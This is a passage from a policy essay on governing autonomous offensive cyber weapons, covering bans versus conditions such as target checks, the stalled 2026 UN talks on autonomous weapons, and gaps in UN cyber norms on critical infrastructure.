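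Supporters of conditions can answer that states will conduct cyber operations anyway, and that target checks and caps reduce the harm right away. A state can adopt these conditions on its own, and many of them also serve its interests. But each state judges its own compliance, so it can call a kill switch reliable for years before anyone learns that it isn't. Like testing, conditions may also make commanders more willing to use a weapon.

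The best compromise is probably to prohibit a few weapons and operations and set conditions on the rest. States could prohibit destructive worms that have no target check, since few military plans require such a weapon and a captured copy would often show whether a state had broken the rule. They could also prohibit autonomous operations against nuclear command systems, which Csernatoni and Pawlak include among their proposed red lines. A breach would be harder to prove, but every nuclear power has a strong interest in avoiding a mistake with these systems. Conditions are more realistic for agents with narrow targets, because states that already want such agents are unlikely to give them up.

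### The UN talks in late 2026

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for weapons that can kill without human control. Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

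Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of resisting stronger language. Support is much wider in the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. A resolution there had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

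Even a binding accord might not cover autonomous offensive software. The expert group's 2026 definition covers only systems that can engage a target lethally, which leaves out most destructive software. Software that cuts a hospital's power might kill patients, but governments could dispute whether it had "engaged" them. Csernatoni and Pawlak suggest that the European Union push for separate constraints on autonomous cyber weapons, modelled on those for lethal autonomous weapons. The constraints on lethal weapons do not yet exist, and the talks on them have been extended to 2028.

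A separate set of UN talks covers state behaviour in cyberspace. States have agreed that international law applies there, and in 2015 they adopted voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. In July 2025 they agreed to move the talks to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was to start work in 2026. The norms apply to a state's conduct whatever tools it uses, so they cover autonomous software in principle, but they set no rules on target checks, self-copying or human approval. According to DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank, states still have no commonly accepted framework for telling a responsible cyberattack from an irresponsible one.

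The norm on critical infrastructure shows how much this leaves open. Under it, states should not conduct activity that breaches their legal obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use. Interface points out that states have no common definition of such infrastructure, and that German law counts only some hospitals as critical. The word "intentionally" is another problem for autonomous weapons, because if an agent disabled a water utility on the way to its target, the state that released it could say it had not intended the damage.
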